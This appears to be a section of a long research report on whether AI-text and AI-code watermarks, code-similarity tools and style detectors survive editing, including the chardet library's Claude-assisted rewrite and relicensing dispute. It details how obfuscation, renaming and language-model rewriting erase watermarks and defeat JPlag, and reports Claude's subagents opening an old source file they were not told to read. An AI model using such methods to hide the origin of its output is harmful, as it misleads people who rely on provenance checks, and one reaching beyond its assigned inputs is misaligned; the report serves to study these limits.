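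Christ and colleagues removed that requirement. Their watermark works with any constant amount of entropy per token, and it survives a limited share of edits even if the person making them knows the detection key. It relies on a new conjecture that scrambled codewords are hard to recognise. The share of edits it is guaranteed to survive falls steeply as the text becomes more predictable. That share is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128.

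Huang and colleagues constructed codes that anyone can write with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can detect. In the version that uses bits, the code in a text of length n can survive n^(1−c) edits, where c is a constant above zero. The tolerable number of edits therefore shrinks as a share of the text as the text gets longer. If c is 0.5, the code can survive 100 edits in 10,000 bits but only 1,000 in a million.

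All these proofs limit the number of edits, regardless of whether the edits preserve meaning. Turning the committee's sentence into the paraphrase given at the start takes at least 11 word insertions, deletions or substitutions. The original has ten words, so ten substitutions could replace it with any other ten-word sentence. A watermark guaranteed to survive that many edits would also flag unrelated text.

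The exact limit is known for substitutions. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes three of the theorem's authors, derives it without assuming any oracles. Suppose an attacker replaces every symbol in a text with one drawn at random from an alphabet of q symbols. The result is random, so a detector with a low false positive rate must not flag it. But a share 1/q of the symbols will stay the same by chance, so the replacement changes only 1 − 1/q of them. No watermark can therefore reliably survive random changes to more than that share, which is half for bits and three quarters for an alphabet of four. The paper also constructs codes that survive any smaller share.

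That limit is a practical problem for some image watermarks. Cropping and resizing a picture changed about half the hidden bits of one leading scheme and erased its watermark, although the picture looked intact. The limit is much less restrictive for a code whose symbols are whole tokens, since it rises to 99.998% with 50,000 possible tokens.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* mentions that a code could also be placed in a representation of the content's meaning. Edits to the content would then become substitutions in that representation. The proof would still cover only a limited number of substitutions, and experiments would have to show whether a faithful paraphrase stays within that limit. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which adds error correction to a token-level watermark, aims to withstand moderate edits and describes arbitrary meaning-preserving changes as an open challenge for watermarks of this kind.

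When a model's weights are public, someone trying to remove the watermark can also alter the model itself. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) gives a proof for this case, but it covers only changes to one set of numbers, the biases in the model's last layer. In its experiments with two fairly small models, the watermark survived other alterations unless they made the responses significantly worse.

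Golowich and Moitra regard robust watermarks as a defence against "honest" or "lazy" adversaries. Their examples are an editor who improves an AI-written news article without trying to hide its origin, and a student who asks for an essay just before the deadline. Anthropic takes a similar view of Claude's watermark. It expects the mark to partly survive light editing and to disappear if someone replaces every word, though it adds that whether the text is then still AI-generated is debatable. Weak watermarks can also help developers keep AI output out of their training data. This matters because, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, repeated training on such output can make models worse. Much of the AI text on the web was probably copied and pasted there, so a watermark for this purpose mainly has to survive copying and pasting.

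## Watermarks in program code

A model has fewer free choices when writing code than when writing English, so a program carries a weaker watermark than a prose passage of the same length. Most of the remaining choices concern names, comments, layout and the order of operations, which people also change when they refactor.

### Where a program has room for a mark

The function `total_price` from the first section leaves the model few choices. After `return subtotal * (1 +`, the model has to write `tax_rate`, because any other name would cause an error or a wrong result. It could have called that variable `rate` in the first line, but every later use must match the first. If each name, keyword and symbol counts as one token, the function has 22 tokens. Six of them are variable names, but they represent only three choices because there are only three variables. The model could also have written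 `tax_rate + 1`, left out `subtotal` or added a comment, but Python's grammar and the task fix nearly everything else.

Renaming the three variables leaves 16 of the 22 tokens in place, but only nine of the 21 adjacent pairs. Most of these pairs are like `* (`, where the next token was nearly fixed, so a watermark could have little effect. No run of five tokens survives, and SynthID-Text usually needs runs of five.

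A stronger bias makes the mark easier to detect but can break the program. In *Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured this with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on short Python tasks. Its code passed 63% of the tests at the first attempt without a watermark, but 29% with a green list. A variant called SWEET, which biases only high-entropy tokens, raised this to 43%, but its detector caught just 56% of the marked programs. European marking duties exclude source code, as a later section explains, so providers can decide whether a mark is worth having fewer programs that work.

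The green-list detector also flagged 27% of the human-written programs, though this figure may be too high. Li and colleagues took their comparison code from the developers of another watermark, STONE. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) later reported three errors in STONE's published code, one of which inflates the scores of unmarked programs. With the errors corrected, STONE's detector still caught only 43% of unmodified marked programs at a 1% false positive rate. SynthID-Text did even worse on code in the test by Nemecek and colleagues described earlier.

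### Marks made during and after generation

The green list, SWEET, STONE and SynthID-Text mark code during generation. Other schemes mark a finished program by choosing between equivalent ways of writing parts of it. They work on code from any model, and someone other than the model's provider can apply them.

Li and colleagues' own scheme, ACW, is of this kind. It has 46 transformations in three groups. Some refactor, for example by turning a loop into a one-line list expression. Others reorder the two sides of an addition or comparison, or tidy the layout. The scheme works as follows:

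1. The software finds the transformations that apply to the program.
2. It puts them in a secret order and applies them one after another.
3. To check a suspect program, the detector applies the same transformations again. If nothing changes, it reports a watermark.

This works because applying a transformation repeatedly has the same effect as applying it once. For instance, one transformation hashes each side of an addition and puts the side with the larger hash first. It might turn `1 + tax_rate` into `tax_rate + 1`, and applying it again would change nothing. An unmarked program has about an even chance of already being in the right order. If six independent transformations each have an even chance of leaving an unmarked program unchanged, all six will do so for only one program in 64.

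ACW's detector caught between 94.5% and 97.9% of marked programs, depending on the model and the task set, and flagged at most 0.17% of human-written ones. Marking took less than a tenth of a second and lowered the test pass rate by less than two percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 95% after Li and colleagues ran an automatic clean-up tool with up to 369 rules.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the detector reports no watermark if even one transformation changes the program. The clean-up tool must therefore have left nearly all of ACW's choices unchanged. It probably favours the same standard style, since ACW borrows some of its transformations from similar tools.

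ACW's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in all 11 of Choi and colleagues' tests, each of which made one kind of change that ACW's style does not share, such as renaming two variables. The uniform zero is suspicious because two of the changes could apply in only 0.2 or 0.3 places per file on average, so they should have left most files untouched. The test software may also have altered the layout, which ACW uses as part of its mark.

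### The first tests of simple edits

In *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), Suresh, Ugare and colleagues reported the first detailed study of whether watermarks in AI-written code survive small edits. They marked Python functions written by Llama-7B using two schemes, a green list and Unigram, which uses one list throughout. The functions averaged about 100 tokens, and the detectors caught fewer than 30% of them individually, so the team tested them in groups of three, which raised the detection rate to between 76% and 79%. They then made five random edits, either all of one kind or a mixture. The table shows the share of marked groups that each detector still caught.

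| Edit | Green list | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Variables renamed | 57% | 20% |
| Code without effect added | 38% | 1% |
| Print statements added | 58% | 32% |
| Error handling added | 22% | 11% |
| Mixture | 34% | 14% |

Results with a second model, CodeLlama-7B, were similar. The edits changed between 5% and 36% of the tokens on average, depending on the kind of edit. Two kinds do not strictly preserve behaviour, because an added print statement changes what the program prints, and added error handling can hide an error that the original would have reported. The clearest evidence therefore comes from renaming and from adding code that has no effect.

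Unigram withstood paraphrase of prose better than the green list, but here it did much worse. Dilution cannot explain this, because lengthening a program by a third with code that had the usual mix of colours would lower its z-score by only about 13%. A more likely cause is that the inserted lines repeat the same few tokens, which always have the same colour in Unigram. If those tokens are red, each insertion lowers the z-score more than ordinary code would. A different key might then have given a very different result.

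### Why detection falls to a coin flip

Five random edits are a mild test compared with an obfuscator, a tool that makes a program hard to read without changing what it does. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, such rewriting can defeat any code watermark that relies on short runs of tokens. Their argument adapts the random walk from the previous section:

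1. The rewriter has a set of changes that preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding a comment. Each change can be reversed, and one option is to do nothing. The rewriter applies them at random, many times.
2. These changes divide all correct programs into separate groups. The rewriter can turn any program into any other in its group but can never leave the group.
3. After enough steps, the result depends only on the group, and no longer on which program in it the rewriter started from.
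4. The assumption, called distribution consistency, is that the detector flags the same share of programs in every group as it does among unmarked programs in general.
5. The detector therefore flags rewritten watermarked programs no more often than unmarked ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, it misses 99% of them.

If the assumption holds at every threshold, marked and unmarked programs have the same spread of scores, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

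This theorem avoids two of the difficulties with the earlier one. The rewriter needs no judge of quality, because every change preserves behaviour, and it does not have to reach every good answer. Instead, the theorem relies heavily on the assumption that whatever the rewriter leaves unchanged is unrelated to the watermark. That would be false if the rewriter only renamed variables and the watermark lay in the choice of loops. It is plausible for a watermark in runs of tokens, because a thorough rewriter breaks up most of those runs and leaves mainly the program's logic.

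The experiments fit the theory closely. The team used a green list, SWEET and SynthID-Text to mark Python and JavaScript programs from two models, then ran four ordinary obfuscators on them. Before obfuscation, each watermark reached an AUC above 0.9 in some settings. Afterwards, only nine of 1,280 results fell outside 0.4–0.6. Shortening the runs from five tokens to two made no difference, although shorter runs do help in prose. The pairs that survived in `total_price` suggest that this is because the many short runs left in code after renaming are mostly ones in which the model had no choice.

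Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption itself by rewriting each of 1,620 strongly marked programs 30 times, with 100 random changes each time. For 96% of the programs, a statistical test found no significant difference between the scores of the 30 rewrites and those of unmarked code. Such a test should wrongly report a difference about 5% of the time, so this result is what we would expect if the assumption always held. But 30 scores are too few to rule out a slight remaining signal, and only 53 of the programs carried a SynthID-Text watermark.

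The study measured quality only by whether the programs passed their tests. Obfuscated code is hard to maintain, and a student who submitted it would attract attention. The results therefore apply best where nobody needs to read the program. They do not show whether a watermark can survive a rewrite that a programmer would be happy to work with.

### When a language model rewrites the program

Choi and colleagues' spread-spectrum watermark, published in July 2026, offers more direct evidence on readable rewrites. It marks finished code with a 24-bit identifier, enough for a four-character name such as "gpt4". Each variable's naming style carries two bits, so `tax_rate` and `taxRate` stand for different values. The watermark also uses eight pairs of equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and the choice within a pair carries one bit wherever either form occurs. A secret key spreads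 the identifier over all these places. Several places can carry the same bit, whose value is then decided by vote, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the bits that the vote gets wrong.

On 1,750 Python files, the detector recovered every identifier and found none in unmarked code. In files averaging 94 lines, it recovered 97.6% of identifiers after the team renamed eight variables, but only 16.2% after they renamed 16. Putting the two sides of every addition and similar operation in a standard order lowered recovery to 29.9%, because such operations are common in Python programs and account for a large share of the votes.

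The team then asked five language models to refactor 250 marked files without changing their behaviour.

| Rewriting model | Identifiers recovered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the five, often left several variables alone or changed the control flow while keeping the names. The other four replaced nearly all the names and forms. The watermark survived only where the rewriting was incomplete, and today's models are stronger than any of these. Choi and colleagues do not report whether the rewritten files still worked. In Dristi and Dwyer's tests, models of this generation often introduced faults, so some of these removals may have broken the code, but the faults were not frequent enough to explain the loss of nearly every identifier.

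Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for watermarks that change only a program's form. If a rewriter's output depends only on what the program does, that output cannot contain any information about the mark, because the marked and unmarked versions do the same thing. The detector would then recover the right identifier only by chance, about once in 17 million attempts.

They suggest adding a generation-time watermark as a second layer of protection. This might help against light edits, but the proof's reasoning also applies to a green-list watermark, because it doesn't affect what the program does either. A watermark could escape the limit only by changing the program's behaviour, which users would rarely accept.

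Real language models do not meet the proof's condition exactly, because they read the original code and may copy some of its names or structure. The newer schemes try to put the watermark in the parts that models tend to keep.

### Schemes designed to survive rewriting

One approach is to keep the original program for comparison. *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark a program by applying selected transformations. To read the mark, the system finds the closest match in a private store of unmarked originals, and a language model identifies which transformations separate the two. After GPT-4o had rewritten the marked programs, the system recovered between 77% and 83% of the bits, depending on the programming language. Two older schemes recovered about 50%, the same as guessing. The marks had only four bits, and if errors were independent, all four would be right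 in about 35% to 49% of programs. The scheme depends on the store of originals, which, like a provider's log, is kept outside the program.

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, October 2026) requires no stored original. Its watermark adds an eight-bit message during generation. Earlier schemes of this type use the preceding tokens to decide which part of the message the next token will carry, so renaming a variable can cause detection errors. SynMark instead makes this choice with a small neural network that assigns the code so far to one of four classes. The network was trained on pairs of equivalent programs to put matching points in the same class. During detection, a second network gives less weight to tokens that seem unreliable.

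SynMark recovered 89% of the bits from unmodified CodeLlama code and 82% after the team renamed every identifier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 87% and 84%. With a third model, OpenCoder, recovery fell from 80% to 64% after one to three structural rewrites, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. The best competing scheme recovered 61%. If errors were independent, a 64% recovery rate per bit would yield all eight correct bits only about 3% of the time. SynMark damaged the code less than its competitors did. OpenCoder solved 40% of the problems without a watermark, 37% with SynMark and 24% to 27% with the other schemes.

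These tests used the same kinds of change as the networks' training, though on different programs. The results also cast doubt on how much the learned classes help. On OpenCoder, average recovery after renaming was 67.5% with or without them. The second network, which the team had trained on transformed code, raised it to 77.6%. For structural rewrites, the classes added about five percentage points and the second network another four. SynMark is not meant to withstand full regeneration. It also assumes that the program carries a watermark and tries only to read the message, so its bit accuracy does not measure how often it would find a mark in human code.

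*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive rewriting by language models. It adds four bits to finished code by changing variable names and syntax. The team trained it on rewrites by the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Over several rounds, the system looked for rewriting strategies that damaged the mark, and the team retrained the watermark to resist them. In one published example, RoCoMark rewrote a loop in a form that the rewriting model left in place, and the mark survived although nearly every variable name changed.

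The team tested RoCoMark on rewrites by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted only programs that still passed their tests. The average AUC was 0.742, and the detector recovered 75% of the bits. On MiMo's rewrites, it detected 46% of marked programs and flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. If a tenth of the programs in a collection were marked and MiMo had rewritten all the marked ones, only about 53% of the programs flagged would be marked. The threshold can't be made stricter because the detector already requires all four bits to match. A longer message would allow a stricter threshold but would be harder to recover.

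Training RoCoMark against rewrites raised its AUC on MiMo's rewrites only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.741. An older scheme, RoSeMary, reached 0.718 without such training. These figures are averages over four strengths of rewriting, the mildest of which made mostly local changes. At the strongest level, an early version of RoCoMark that had not yet been trained on rewrites had an AUC of 0.614.

SynMark has been shown to withstand only the kinds of edit it was trained on, and even then structural changes removed much of the message. RoCoMark has gone somewhat further. Its average AUC across all five models was about the same as for MiMo alone, so what it learned was not specific to MiMo, which produced its training data. But the watermark survives only partly, and only if the rewriting model keeps some of the original structure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept less of the watermark than the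 other models. None of these results shows a watermark surviving full regeneration, in which the new program keeps none of the old one's structure. Translation into another programming language comes closer to full regeneration, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work.

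## Code-similarity tools and the rewritten chardet library

A code-similarity tool needs no watermark, because it compares a program directly with a suspected original. Teachers use such tools to find copied homework, and companies use related ones to trace copied components. The best known in teaching are MOSS, from Stanford University, and JPlag, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Both compare programs by structure and ignore names and layout, so the renaming that erases many code watermarks hardly affects them, though restructuring affects them much more. In March 2026, JPlag's scores became part of a copyright dispute after a complete rewrite of chardet, a popular library.

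### How the tools compare two programs

JPlag first parses each program and replaces every element that matters with a label for its type, such as "loop" or "call". Programmers call these labels tokens too, but they stand for pieces of structure, whereas a language model's tokens are pieces of text. Names, data types and values drop out. Here is the earlier function `total_price`, restructured so that it adds up the prices in a loop:

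```python
def total_price(items, tax_rate):
    subtotal = 0
    for price in items:
        subtotal += price
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

It returns the same result as the original for prices in whole cents. The table shows the three versions of the function using simplified JPlag labels.

| Version | Structural tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | function, parameter, parameter, assignment, call, return, end of function |
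| Renamed | function, parameter, parameter, assignment, call, return, end of function |
| With a loop | function, parameter, parameter, assignment, loop, assignment, end of loop, return, end of function |

JPlag finds the longest run of tokens that two programs share, sets it aside, and repeats the search until no shared run reaches a minimum length. If M tokens match and the programs have A and B tokens, it reports two scores:

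average similarity = 2M / (A + B)

maximum similarity = M / min(A, B)

All seven tokens of the renamed version match the original, so the average and maximum similarity are both 100%. The version with a loop shares its first four tokens and its last two with the original. If the minimum match length is three, JPlag discards the last two, which leaves an average of 8/16, or 50%, and a maximum of 4/7, or 57%. With a minimum of five, both scores are zero.

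Real tools require much longer runs, because almost any two programs share short ones by chance. This reduces false positives, but it also means that one change in the middle of a long run can leave two pieces that are both too short to count. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two small edits break up the matches in a short function that prints square roots. One edit turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and the other moves an addition into the print statement. The two versions still share four runs, but all are shorter than three tokens, so the similarity is 0%.

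MOSS compares fingerprints instead of whole sequences. It uses a hash function to turn every run of k tokens into a number, slides a window across these numbers, and keeps the smallest number in each position of the window as a fingerprint. For example, if the numbers are 52, 31, 88, 17, 64 and 40 and the window covers three at a time, the smallest is 31 in the first window and 17 in the other three, so MOSS stores only 31 and 17. Two programs that share a run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, where w is the width of the window, are certain to have a fingerprint in common. With k at 5 and w at 3, a shared run of seven tokens is enough, but an edit every few tokens defeats this method too.

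### Disguised homework

For a long time these weaknesses mattered little in teaching, because a student who could restructure a program thoroughly enough to escape JPlag could usually have done the assignment. Automatic tools made that skill unnecessary, first with programs that insert useless statements and later with language models.

Maisch and colleagues, from the group that develops JPlag, tried to undo such changes before JPlag compares the programs. Their system, Nocte, converts each program into a graph of its structure and data flow, then applies 14 rules that replace equivalent forms with one standard form. For example, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and removes any variable that the program uses only once. It also deletes statements that have no effect and puts independent statements in a fixed order.

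The team tested Nocte on more than 1,000 student Java programs from four assignments, whose average solution lengths ranged from 85 to 1,529 lines. They made disguised copies in three ways and measured how much higher the median similarity was between a copy and its original than between two unrelated programs. A larger gap makes the copy easier for a teacher to spot.

- When a program inserted useless statements, the gap with Nocte was 80 to 99 percentage points. An earlier method from the same group, which merges matches that an edit has interrupted, managed 8 to 58.
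- When a program applied random refactorings, the gap was 76 to 92 points with Nocte and 23 to 39 with the earlier method.
- When GPT-4 rewrote the programs, Nocte was hardly better than plain JPlag. The earlier method did slightly better, but neither separated copies clearly from unrelated work.

The second result overstates how well Nocte handles refactoring, because the test used only kinds of refactoring that its rules cover. None of the 14 rules would turn the loop in `total_price` back into a call to `sum`. Somebody could add a rule for this, but no list of rules can be complete. A complete list would give all equivalent programs the same standard form, so comparing those forms would show whether any two programs are equivalent. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

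GPT-4's copies were less of a threat than this suggests. Their similarity scores varied widely, and many stayed well above those of unrelated programs even in plain JPlag. But GPT-4 is several generations old, it could not process the longest programs, and its rewrites were not guaranteed to work. The figures are therefore little evidence of what a current model would do with the same homework.

High scores can also mislead. The team also asked a model to write 50 solutions from an assignment's description alone. Measured with Nocte, these were about 17 percentage points more similar to one another than human solutions were. Two students who each ask a chatbot for an answer may therefore hand in similar programs without having seen each other's work.

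### Comparing what programs do

Since structure is easy to change, some researchers compare behaviour. A software birthmark is a trait that a program has without anyone planting it, and that a copy should inherit. It might be the order in which the program calls the operating system. In 2004 Ginger Myles and Christian Collberg proposed using the path a program takes through its code on a given input. A good birthmark must survive meaning-preserving changes and differ between independently written programs.

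It is hard to have both, because independent solutions to the same task also behave alike. The call to `sum` in `total_price` is a little more distinctive, but the version with a loop doesn't contain it. Birthmarks are more useful in large programs, where an author makes many incidental decisions that users never notice, such as which file to open first.

A shared bug, like an invented street that appears on two maps, is better evidence of copying than shared correct behaviour, though both programs may have taken the bug from a common source, such as a textbook. Shared behaviour is weakest as evidence when one program is meant to replace another, because the author has to reproduce what the old program does, sometimes including mistakes that users have come to depend on.

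### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a replacement of this kind. It is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses, so that other software can turn the bytes into the right letters. Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006 by porting Mozilla's C++ detector. He released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that lets anyone modify the library but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. People now download it more than 130 million times a month.

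Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, says he started again because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library and because the old design became slower with every language he added. In late February 2026 he rewrote the library in five days with Claude, and on 2 March released it as version 7.0.0. The original release note, in chardet's *Changelog* (2026), describes a ground-up rewrite under the MIT licence. It presents the new version as a direct replacement because the library's name and public interface had not changed. The MIT licence has no copyleft condition, so companies can build the code into closed products. The new version was 41 times as fast as the old one and more accurate.

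Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Blanchard replied that JPlag had found version 7.0.0 to be at most 1.29% similar to the release before it. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces much of the exchange. Blanchard's later, fuller account gives the figure as 1.30% and compares many other pairs of versions.

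| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

JPlag found three shared runs of tokens between chardet 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totaling 47 of the roughly 3,600 tokens in the new version. None of them looks like copying. One consists of import statements, another sets up a command-line tool, and the third matches a list of language codes with a series of unrelated variables.

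The row for 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 shows that the average can be misleading. Blanchard agrees that 6.0.0 derives from 5.2.0, since he carried the detection code forward unchanged. But the average is only 3.30%, because he also added a lot of other code, which increased B in the formula without adding matches. The maximum still shows the inheritance because it divides by the size of the smaller program. Both figures are low for 7.0.0.

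Blanchard also ran Copydetect, an open-source program that uses MOSS's fingerprint method. Its highest match, 59%, was for a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. The old and new versions of the main detector file matched by about 10%. Part of that match is the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose. The rest includes a table of equivalent encodings, such as "ascii" and "Windows-1252". Blanchard argues that any programmer would arrive at such a table from published standards, but according to his own log, Claude had read the old detector file and extracted a table of encoding names from it, so copying is at least as likely an explanation as coincidence.

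### Whose argument the evidence supports

Pilgrim's argument is based on how the new code was written. He wrote that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", so it made no difference that they called the result a complete rewrite or used a code generator. He is largely right on the facts. Blanchard had worked on chardet for more than a decade. He told Claude not to use the old code, and initially said that he had started in an empty repository without access to it. But Willison noticed that the published plan referred to one of the old files, and Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts and found that Claude had read at least five of them.

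Blanchard had asked for three of the five files, mainly for their data about languages and encodings, and had written nearly all the code in them. Claude read a fourth to check some parameter names. The fifth was the old detector file, which Claude's subagents (helper processes it starts for part of a task) opened without being told to. Blanchard had written 510 of its 567 lines and Pilgrim 32. Claude had already finished the new detection engine by then, so the file could have influenced only later work.

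Claude had also almost certainly learned from chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old library from memory, it explained much of the design correctly but left out several components and made up names for states that have only numbers in the real code. This suggests Claude could not have recited the source, though it could have reused the ideas.

Blanchard answers that exposure to the earlier code does not make version 7.0.0 a derivative work. In copyright law, a derivative work takes protected material from an earlier one, and he maintains that version 7.0.0 takes none. American courts commonly set aside a program's ideas, its standard techniques and anything the task dictates, then compare what is left, which can include how the program is organised. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running score. The new one passes the data through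 12 successive stages that eliminate candidate encodings. Detectors from Google and Mozilla, written separately, use broadly similar techniques, which supports his view that the problem leads programmers to them.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write the current version of the LGPL, wrote on GitHub in late March that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression from the earlier versions in 7.0.0 or proposed another workable theory of how the licence had been broken. Fontana was more critical of the choice of the MIT licence in a Fedora mailing-list discussion that Beasley (2026) started. If nobody owns the copyright in AI-generated code, it is unclear what a licence can govern. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker considers Fontana's copyright analysis probably right, but sees reusing the name as a possible misstep because it encourages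 users to treat the rewrite as the next version of the old library.

Fontana's argument seems the strongest of the three on the legal question, because someone who claims infringement normally has to show what was taken. It also allows for a different conclusion if somebody finds material that was taken. But it does not support Blanchard's stronger statement that 7.0.0 is "an independent work". Blanchard's requirements came from long experience with the old library, and some of its data went into the new one.

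### What a low score leaves open

A low JPlag score means that two programs share few long runs of structure. This rules out a copy with only the names changed and makes a light refactoring very unlikely, but it does not show that the second author worked independently. In the example from Maisch and colleagues, two edits reduced the score to zero, although one version was still obviously made from the other.

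Corbet (2026) argues in *The relicensing of chardet* that if a language model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a similarity tool would find little in common, but most people would still call the result derived. Chardet itself began as a translation, since Pilgrim's first version was a port from C++ to Python. Nobody treated the port as a new work because the language had changed, and according to Blanchard it inherited its licence from Mozilla's code.

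Blanchard's search for surviving lines has the same limitation. He used Git, which records changes to the code, to look for lines by Pilgrim in 7.0.0, and found none even with its most thorough setting for detecting copies. But this search depends on the text of the lines, so it would also find none in a careful paraphrase.

The JPlag figures would also be easier to interpret with a control. Blanchard's tables do not include charset-normalizer, another Python library that does the same job as chardet. Its score against chardet 6.0.0 would show how much two separately written detectors usually share. If that score were also about 1%, the figure for 7.0.0 would be normal for unrelated programs, though a thorough enough rewrite could also score that low.

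Comparing the two libraries' behaviour would not have settled the matter. Version 7.0.0 returned some encoding names differently from the 5.x releases, but Blanchard made version 7.1.0 return the old names by default. He chose to make those names match, so the match is not evidence of where the code came from.

### Clean rooms and records of the process

In clean-room development, a company controls and records how its engineers write the new program, rather than comparing the finished programs. Willison gives the example of Compaq's 1982 clone of the IBM BIOS, the basic software that starts a PC. One team studied the original and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had not seen the original, wrote new code from the specification alone.

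If the barrier between the teams holds, any resemblance must come from the specification, the task or chance. Copyright allows independent creation of the same thing, so a developer with good records can defend even a program with a high similarity score. The law does not require a clean room, however. Blanchard calls the method "a means to an end, not the end itself", and acknowledges that his rewrite only approximated a clean room. He knew the old code when he wrote the specification, and Claude, which acted as the second team, had probably been exposed to it too.

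Even so, his records are unusually complete. He published the transcripts of every session, so outsiders can see which files Claude opened and in what order. Meeker calls the effort one of the more conscientious of its kind. The transcripts cannot show what Claude drew from its training. Only using a model that had never seen chardet would reliably remove that doubt, and few such models are likely to exist because the library is so common.

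Armin Ronacher takes a simpler view in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*. He is a programmer who had long wanted chardet under another licence, and he describes himself as very biased. He argues that if someone throws away all the code and starts from scratch, the result is a new ship with the old name. He says Claude worked only from the interface and the tests, but the transcripts show that it had more than that.

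### After March 2026

On 24 March Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which imposes no conditions, not even keeping the author's name. This largely avoids the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code. He applied the change to all earlier 7.x releases, and chardet's *Changelog* now describes 7.0.0 as a 0BSD-licensed rewrite without mentioning that it first appeared under MIT.

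Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, is leading an analysis of the case. Posting as bkuhn, he warned that it would take a long time and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. No findings appear to be public yet. The Linux distribution Fedora (2026) lists chardet 6.0.0.post1, the last release before the rewrite, for its version 44. Blanchard has continued to develop the new code. According to chardet's *Performance* page, a development version of 7.6.1 correctly identified 99.7% of 3,138 test files, compared with 84.4% for 6.0.0.

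Other rewrites have followed. In October the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of free programs modelled on seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. Thomas reportedly built them with Claude and describes them as clean-room work based on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, cautions that outsiders do not yet know how much of the code Claude wrote. Unlike chardet's source code, Adobe's is private, so Claude is much less likely to have learned from it. But this also means outsiders have no original to compare the new programs with and must rely on whatever Thomas can document about the process.

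Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's recent Macs, responded to the same trend in November by announcing a move from the permissive MIT licence to the GPL, a stricter relative of the LGPL. The move followed what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) describes as licence laundering with language models. A Russian report, *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), adds that makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal copies, and that some had rewritten code with AI tools to hide where it came from. The GPL gives the project stronger rights over modified versions, but to enforce them against a rewritten clone, the project would still have to show that the clone came from its code.

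## Detectors that judge AI style without a watermark

Style detectors need neither a watermark key nor a suspected original. Most either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Paraphrasing can remove the patterns that either kind relies on, but a language model used for paraphrasing also adds patterns of its own.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

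When a language model writes, it mostly picks tokens to which it has given a high probability. People more often pick tokens to which the model would have given a low one. A detector can therefore run a finished text through a model and calculate its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the perplexity would be about 2.2. Replacing the first with a word whose probability was 0.05 would raise the perplexity to about 3.8 if the other probabilities stayed the same. Detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that AI wrote the text.

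Perplexity also depends on the subject and the kind of text, so newer methods adjust for this. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compares several of them. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls. The fall tends to be larger for AI text, because a model's own wording is usually close to the most probable version. Binoculars uses two models and compares the text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other. An unusual subject raises both figures, so it affects the result less. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text.

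### Training a classifier on examples

Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. The accuracy of such a classifier depends on which models wrote the AI examples it learned from.

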